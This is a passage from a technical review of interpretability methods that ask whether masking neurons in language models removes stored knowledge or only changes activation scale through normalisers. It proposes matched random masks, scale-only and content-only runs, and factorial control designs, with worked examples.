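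The constant has a built-in advantage because Li and Janson trained a separate one for each component to make restoring that component work as well as possible. This could inflate the highest scores, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since they measured the scores on facts they had not used for training, and the same procedure gave the middle layers scores near zero. Their comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the length of the noisy vectors.

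### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a few MLP neurons express a given fact. On average, zeroing the coefficients of the neurons they identified lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling those coefficients raised it. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, disputed this interpretation. They found that such edits shift probabilities but rarely change the answer the model ranks first.

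A change of scale could produce both results for some facts. In the three-coordinate example, zeroing the neuron that writes $(0,0,2)$ into the stream $(2,1,2)$ makes the model more confident in answer A. Doubling the neuron's coefficient lengthens the stream to $(2,1,4)$ and makes the model less confident.

| Coefficient | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroed | 0.936 | 0.064 |
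| Unchanged | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Doubled | 0.787 | 0.213 |

If B is the correct answer, the neuron looks just like a knowledge neuron for B. Zeroing it lowers B's probability and doubling it raises that probability, but the model ranks A first throughout, as Niu's group would predict.

If A is correct, the same neuron has the opposite effect, and Dai's result cannot come from it. This difference holds for any number of answers. Suppose the final normaliser multiplies every logit $z_i$ by a factor $\beta$. The probability $p_i$ then changes at the rate

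$$\frac{d \log p_i}{d\beta} = z_i - \sum_k p_k z_k.$$

The top-ranked answer's logit is at least as high as the weighted average on the right, so shortening the stream cannot by itself lower that answer's probability. A researcher could therefore separate the facts that the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. If zeroing shortens the stream but still lowers the probability of a correct, top-ranked answer, the final normaliser alone cannot explain the loss. The researcher would need to measure the stream's length, because removing a neuron that cancels part of the stream makes it longer and reverses the prediction.

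Changing the final normaliser's divisor does not change the ranking of answers, ignoring LayerNorm's bias. So in the rare cases where the top answer changes, the edit must have removed direct evidence or changed what a later layer computed, possibly through an earlier normaliser.

Removing a real but small piece of evidence would also lower the correct answer's probability without changing the ranking, so the finding that the top answer rarely changes does not show that scale is the cause. If the correct answer leads by 3 logits and the neurons supply 1 of them, it still leads by 2 after zeroing. Niu's result is therefore strong evidence that these neurons do not hold the whole fact, but weaker evidence that they hold none of it.

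### Training a mask to leave other behaviour intact

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, trained a mask to find the weights that a chosen set of facts depends on. The mask zeroes individual weights rather than whole value vectors. In outline, the training minimises a sum of three terms,

$$L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{preserve}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{size}},$$

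where the first is low when the model can no longer produce the chosen facts, the second is low when it still behaves normally on other facts and ordinary text, and the third is low when the mask removes few weights. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between these aims.

The second term limits general damage. If the mask zeroed enough weights to change the length of the residual stream on every input, it would usually disturb the model's predictions on ordinary text, and training would then shift the mask towards other weights. A ranking based only on how strongly neurons respond, like the one Hong and colleagues use, doesn't penalise this damage.

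But the term penalises damage only on the text it covers, so it allows a change of scale that affects only the chosen facts. In an earlier version of the three-coordinate example, removing $(0,0,2)$ caused a later neuron to fire and lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.881 to 0.311. Suppose the neuron writing $(0,0,2)$ is active only on prompts about one composer. A mask that removes this neuron makes the model fail on those prompts and leaves every other prediction unchanged. The mask satisfies the objective almost perfectly, although the removed vector contained nothing about either answer.

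The same could happen without any change of scale if the weight only helps the model recognise the composer's name and the birthplace is stored elsewhere. Training can also make these cases more likely, because it searches a huge number of possible masks for one that prevents the right answer, and any way of preventing it counts equally. A successful mask shows that the model depends on the removed weights for those facts, and much less for the preserved text. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the facts are stored in those weights.

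### When the method has mattered most

Many of the clearest disagreements come from GPT-2 models, where average activations are often far from zero. Disagreements also occur in newer models, such as the larger specificity gap in Llama-3.2-3B, but that model's neuron circuits were still specific under both methods.

How much of the model a researcher removes can matter as much as the replacement value. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their zeroing experiment with masks of different sizes.

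| Share of units zeroed | Drop, selected units | Drop, random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1 per cent | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5 per cent | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

At 5 per cent, masking random units did more than four fifths as much damage as masking the selected ones. The neuron circuits for which zeroing and mean-ablation broadly agreed were much smaller, averaging 2,242 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, or just under 1 per cent of its MLP neurons. That agreement is weak evidence that the two methods would agree for masks that remove 10 to 50 per cent of the value vectors in most layers. However, the 5 per cent result came from masking residual stream coordinates, so general damage might grow at a different rate when value vectors are removed.

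The replacement value also matters when the model needs information that is the same in every prompt. Miller and colleagues recommend zeroing if researchers want the name-completion circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean values if they take that behavior as given. The same choice arises with facts, as in the earlier example of the composers' birthplaces.

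The replacement value affects conclusions about location most when researchers use the size of the damage to decide which parts to keep. Hong and colleagues instead ranked neurons by their coefficients before masking any of them. Using means instead of zeros would therefore not change which vectors they selected, but it could change how specialised each model appears.

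## Which controls separate lost knowledge from a changed scale?

When researchers conclude from masking that a set of value vectors matters for a concept, they rely on two premises:

1. Masking the set lowers the model's accuracy on questions about the concept.
2. Nothing else that the masking did accounts for the fall.

If a model answers questions about some knowledge less accurately after a set of neurons is zeroed, and the drop comes from losing that knowledge, then the model depended on the set for it. The first premise is easy to check, ideally on questions that weren't used to choose the set. The second is harder to check because zeroing also removes each neuron's average contribution, changes the divisors of later normalisers, and does whatever general damage comes from deleting that many vectors. To defend the second premise, researchers need controls, which are additional runs where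 some of these causes are present and others are not.

### Dependence and storage

Even if both premises hold, they show only that the model needs the vectors, not that the vectors store the fact. A model may need a vector because the vector contains the fact, helps the model recognise the question, or passes on a fact stored elsewhere.

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) tested the effect of zeroing parts of a separate memory, made up of expert transformations and a routing step that selects among them. Zeroing the experts reduced recall of single facts to almost nothing, and so did zeroing the routing step with the experts intact. Recall depends on both, but the facts may be stored in the experts alone, so losing recall when the routing step is zeroed doesn't show that the facts are stored there.

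Similarly, successfully editing a fact in a layer may not show that the fact is stored there. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used causal tracing, gradients and the removal of MLP layers to locate factual recall in two models, LLaDA and Dream. The three methods largely agreed within each model, but the layers they identified matched the best layers for editing closely in LLaDA (correlation 0.98) and only loosely in Dream (0.33). *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) suggests that an edit can succeed by changing a step the model needs, even if the knowledge is stored elsewhere.

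*Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes a formal method for locating a memory using four criteria: specificity, reactivation, sufficiency and necessity. Masking tests necessity, and comparing the concept questions with unrelated ones tests specificity. A claim about storage would also need at least some evidence of sufficiency, for example that restoring the vectors brings back the answer.

### When masking changes nothing

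A score that stays the same after masking does not show that the vectors were irrelevant. The model may have a second copy of the fact, or later layers may compensate for the masked vectors.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a proof that no score computed for each part separately in the intact model can always identify a backup. If a backup contributes only when the main route is missing, removing the backup alone has no effect, just as removing a part that does nothing has no effect. In GPT-2 small's name-completion task, removing the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times the summed damage of removing each group separately.

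Removing a component and restoring it can also give very different results. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) restored the normal output of one of the main heads in the same task while the model processed an altered prompt. This raised the gap between the two names by 2.58 logits, more than restoring any other head did. Giving the head its altered output during a normal run lowered the gap by only 0.29 logits, so a researcher who ran only the second experiment would have thought the head fairly unimportant.

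Interpreting a null result requires masking the suspected copies of the knowledge together, or testing whether restoring the vectors helps. Null results also need the controls for scale, because a change of scale can hide a loss by strengthening the evidence that remains.

### A matched random mask

The simplest control removes the same number of other vectors from the same layers. If this lowers accuracy on the concept just as much, the original drop is not evidence that the chosen vectors in particular store the concept. But neurons chosen for their response to a concept usually have larger coefficients than random ones, so removing an equal number of random neurons tends to subtract a shorter vector from the layer's output and change its scale less.

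The control should therefore also match the length of the removed vector. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this for directions found with a sparse autoencoder. It adds other directions to the control set in random order until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as long as the original set's. For value vectors, a researcher could draw many random sets with the same number of vectors as the original and keep those whose combined contribution also has the right length. The lengths should match separately on the concept questions and the unrelated ones, because the same mask can remove a longer vector on one than on the other.

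Control neurons need to match the neurons under study in their coefficients as well as the size of their weights. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. Removing the same number of neurons with large weights harmed performance but did not cause a complete collapse, which is good evidence that large weights alone do not explain the result. But what a mask removes also depends on the coefficients, and a neuron with large weights may have a coefficient near zero on the prompt, so masking it would remove little.

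For large masks, a matched random set may not exist. If the mask takes the half of a layer that responds most strongly to the concept, the only non-overlapping set of equal size is the half that responds less strongly. A mask for another concept, chosen by the same rule, can serve as a substitute. One can then separately remove the vectors the two masks share and those unique to each, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does with heads and MLP layers. If removing the unique vectors harms their own concept more than others, but removing the shared vectors harms all concepts similarly, the shared vectors probably have a general function.

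### Changing the scale without removing anything

A scale-only run keeps every value vector but shrinks the layer's output to the length it had under the mask. The researcher records the output length $|M'_t|$ at each token position $t$ of the masked run, then repeats the prompt with no mask and replaces each output $M_t$ with

$$M^{\text{scale}}_t = \frac{|M'_t|}{|M_t|}\,M_t.$$

If accuracy falls in this run, the model is sensitive to the size of the layer's output even when no vector is missing.

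In Gemma 2, this shrinking has to happen after the normaliser that follows the MLP, because otherwise the normaliser would divide by a smaller number and undo it. Both lengths should also be measured after the normaliser. They may be almost equal, since the normaliser keeps the output near its usual length. The run would then show little effect, even though the mask has greatly enlarged the surviving vectors.

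Another weakness of the scale-only run is that it shrinks the evidence for the answer along with everything else. In the three-coordinate example, the stream before the layer was $(1,1,0)$, one neuron added $(1,0,0)$ and another added $(0,0,2)$. Zeroing the second neuron raised the probability of A from 0.881 to 0.936, only because the divisor changed. The scale-only run shrinks the layer's output from $(1,0,2)$ to about $(0.45, 0, 0.89)$. The probability of A falls to 0.796 because the first neuron's evidence for A is now less than half as strong.

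A variant avoids this by keeping the layer's output unchanged and making every normaliser divide by the number it used in the masked run. In the example, the stream stays at $(2,1,2)$ but the normaliser divides it by 2.24 instead of 3, so the probability of A is 0.936, the same as in the masked run. When a mask covers many layers, however, lost content causes some of the change in later divisors, so this variant can overestimate the effect of scale.

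### Removing content without changing the scale

Conversely, a content-only run applies the mask but freezes every normaliser, including any at the exit of an MLP layer, at its divisors from the intact run. Researchers should first check that freezing alone doesn't change the model's output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this by replaying the recorded divisors in an unmasked model, which reproduced the original logits to within 0.001.

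When the mask covers several layers, the frozen divisors must come from the intact run to remove the whole scale effect. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* instead used the divisor that each normaliser would have had just before each deletion. Deletions in earlier layers have already changed the stream by then, so this removes only the part of the scale effect caused by the latest deletion.

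The divisors are also specific to particular tokens, so if the masked model generates a different answer from the intact one, the positions no longer correspond. For open-ended questions, the easiest solution is to give every version of the model the same text and measure the probability of a fixed answer.

### Combining the four runs

In an invented example, a model answers 80 per cent of the questions about a concept correctly, and masking a set of vectors lowers this to 50 per cent. The other two runs give 68 and 60 per cent.

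| | Scale of the intact run | Scale of the masked run |
|---|---|---|
| All vectors present | 80 (intact) | 68 (scale-only) |
| Chosen vectors removed | 60 (content-only) | 50 (masked) |

Changing only the scale costs 12 points and removing only the content costs 20. These add up to 32 points, but the mask costs 30. The difference is the interaction between the two changes:

$$80 - 68 - 60 + 50 = 2.$$

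Some questions go wrong under each change alone, so the sum counts them twice. Others may go wrong only when both changes are made together, so the sum leaves them out. The interaction is the number counted twice minus the number left out. On 100 questions, an interaction of 2 could mean that 7 were counted twice and 5 left out, or that 2 were counted twice and none left out.

Because content and scale interact, no single division of the 30 points is correct. Removing the content lowers the score by 20 points at the intact scale and by 18 at the masked scale. Changing the scale lowers it by 12 points with the vectors present and by 10 without them. The researcher can attribute 18 to 20 of the 30 points to removing the content and 10 to 12 to the change of scale. It would be wrong to attribute all 30 to either lost knowledge or scale alone.

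The 20 points include the effect of losing the neurons' average contributions, so they don't measure lost knowledge alone. A fifth run, with mean values in place of zeros and the normalisers still frozen, would help separate the two. If it gave 66 per cent, losing the neurons' response to the prompt would account for 14 of the 20 points, and losing their average contributions would account for the other 6.

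The interaction can be much larger than in this example. On a name-completion task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small with outputs from an altered prompt. Replacing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 4.75, and replacing all the other heads lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, less than replacing the circuit alone. The other heads raised the difference when the circuit was intact but lowered it when the circuit was ablated, so no single number describes their contribution. If a masking experiment produced an interaction this large, the researcher could report the four results but could not sensibly say how much of the loss was due to scale.

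Vaidyanathan's group also proved that for smooth measures such as a logit gap, the interaction is small when the changes are small or when later layers respond almost linearly. Accuracy is not smooth, because each answer is either right or wrong, so it can show an interaction even when the effects of the two changes on the logits add up. The four runs should therefore measure both accuracy and the logit gap.

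### Replacement values, mask sizes and other measures

Running the mask with at least two replacement values tests whether the result depends on using zero, but only if the values differ substantially. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared zeroing weights in a small Gemma model with setting them to the average of the whole matrix, and found similar behaviour. The averages were only about 0.2 per cent as large as the weights they replaced, so the two interventions were nearly identical. For value vectors, each neuron's mean activation and its activation on another prompt are better alternatives to zero.

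Plotting accuracy against mask size shows whether the chosen vectors matter from the start or only after the mask has removed many of them. If the concept depends on a few vectors, accuracy should fall early and then level off, while a matched random mask should have little effect at first.

The difficulty of the questions can distort such a curve. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, deleting a quarter of the memory's expert parameters left recall of single facts at 99.7 per cent but lowered accuracy on questions that combine two facts from 81 to 52 per cent. Deleting half left single-fact recall at 79 per cent and two-fact accuracy at 2 per cent. Both kinds of question drew on the same memory, but the two-fact questions were more fragile. Concept questions and unrelated questions should therefore start with similar logit gaps as well as similar accuracy.

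Weakening the same vectors gradually also helps. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reduced the output of the three main heads in steps of a quarter. The backups' output grew steadily, to 1.15 times its original size, while that of random heads barely changed. Full deletion measures only one point on such a curve, and Ahmad and colleagues note that one point cannot distinguish a component that suddenly switches on from one that responds in proportion. A sudden drop in accuracy as the vectors weaken might mean that a later neuron has crossed its threshold, as in the earlier ReLU example.

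Finally, accuracy alone hides differences that three other measures reveal:

- The logit gap between the right answer and its strongest rival shows losses too small to change the answer.
- A fall in the right answer's rank rules out the final normaliser as the only cause (leaving aside LayerNorm's bias).
- The entropy of the prediction shows whether the model has become less certain about everything or has moved confidently to another answer.

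### A control matched on damage

*Conditional Co-Ablation* finds that removing the three main heads exposes the backups, but any equally harmful removal might do the same. The paper tests this with an unusually strict control. It tries 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeps the 16 that best match the main heads in damage to the task, size of the change in the model's output distribution, and average depth.

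They then used new prompts to test how well each removal identified the backups, using the same ROC measure as before, where guessing gives 0.5. Removing the main heads scored 0.944 and 0.934 on two sets of prompts. Removing the 16 matched sets of heads scored 0.397 and 0.405 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.13.

An unmatched control could not have shown this as clearly. Removing unmatched random sets of three heads slightly improved the model's performance on average, while removing the main heads made it worse, but that difference could have come from the strength of the disturbance. Using sets matched for strength makes that explanation much less plausible, so the identity of the removed heads must matter. The experiment covers only three heads in one small model, and it concerns the response to a removal rather than stored facts.

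A masking study cannot copy this design exactly. The researchers could match their controls on damage because they were measuring which backups appeared. If a masking study measures the fall in accuracy on a concept, control masks chosen to cause the same fall would remove the difference it is meant to detect. The controls should instead match the concept mask on harm to unrelated questions and on changes in the normalisers' divisors.

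### Objections to the controls

One objection is that frozen normalisers put the model in states that no input would produce, so a content-only run may itself harm the model. Rushing and Nanda make the same point about ablation in general, so it applies to ordinary zeroing too. Freezing the normalisers for the matched random mask as well helps test for this. If that mask then does little harm, freezing is unlikely to be what hurts the model under the concept mask. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* found that freezing helped one model and harmed another, but it has no accuracy results for a matched control, so the difference is hard to interpret.

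Another objection to matching on length is that vectors of equal length can point in different directions. Removing a vector a tenth as long as the residual stream makes the next normaliser enlarge what is left by 11 per cent if the vector points along the stream, but shrink it by about 0.5 per cent if the vector is at right angles to the stream. Matching on the change in divisor or freezing the normalisers under both masks solves this problem. Neither method matches how later layers use the removed direction, but the experiment is partly meant to detect that.

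A third difficulty is that each control needs its own baseline. In the grammar experiments of Kryvosheieva and colleagues, replacing random units with their mean values did more than three times as much damage as zeroing them. Comparing a mean-ablated concept mask with a zeroed random mask would therefore be misleading. A full design applies each combination of replacement value and normaliser setting to both masks. With two replacement values and two normaliser settings, this takes eight masked runs plus the intact one.

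If a full design takes too much compute, some pairs of controls are especially useful because they fail in different ways. The scale-only run weakens the evidence but lets the normalisers work as usual. The content-only run keeps the surviving evidence at its old strength but can give later layers vectors of unusual length. If the two runs agree, neither fault easily explains the result. Mean values insert no facts from another prompt but can leave the residual stream vector too short, while resampling better preserves its length but may insert a wrong answer. A matched random mask accounts for the general harm of removing that much from the model, and freezing the normalisers under both masks removes the scale differences that remain after matching on length.
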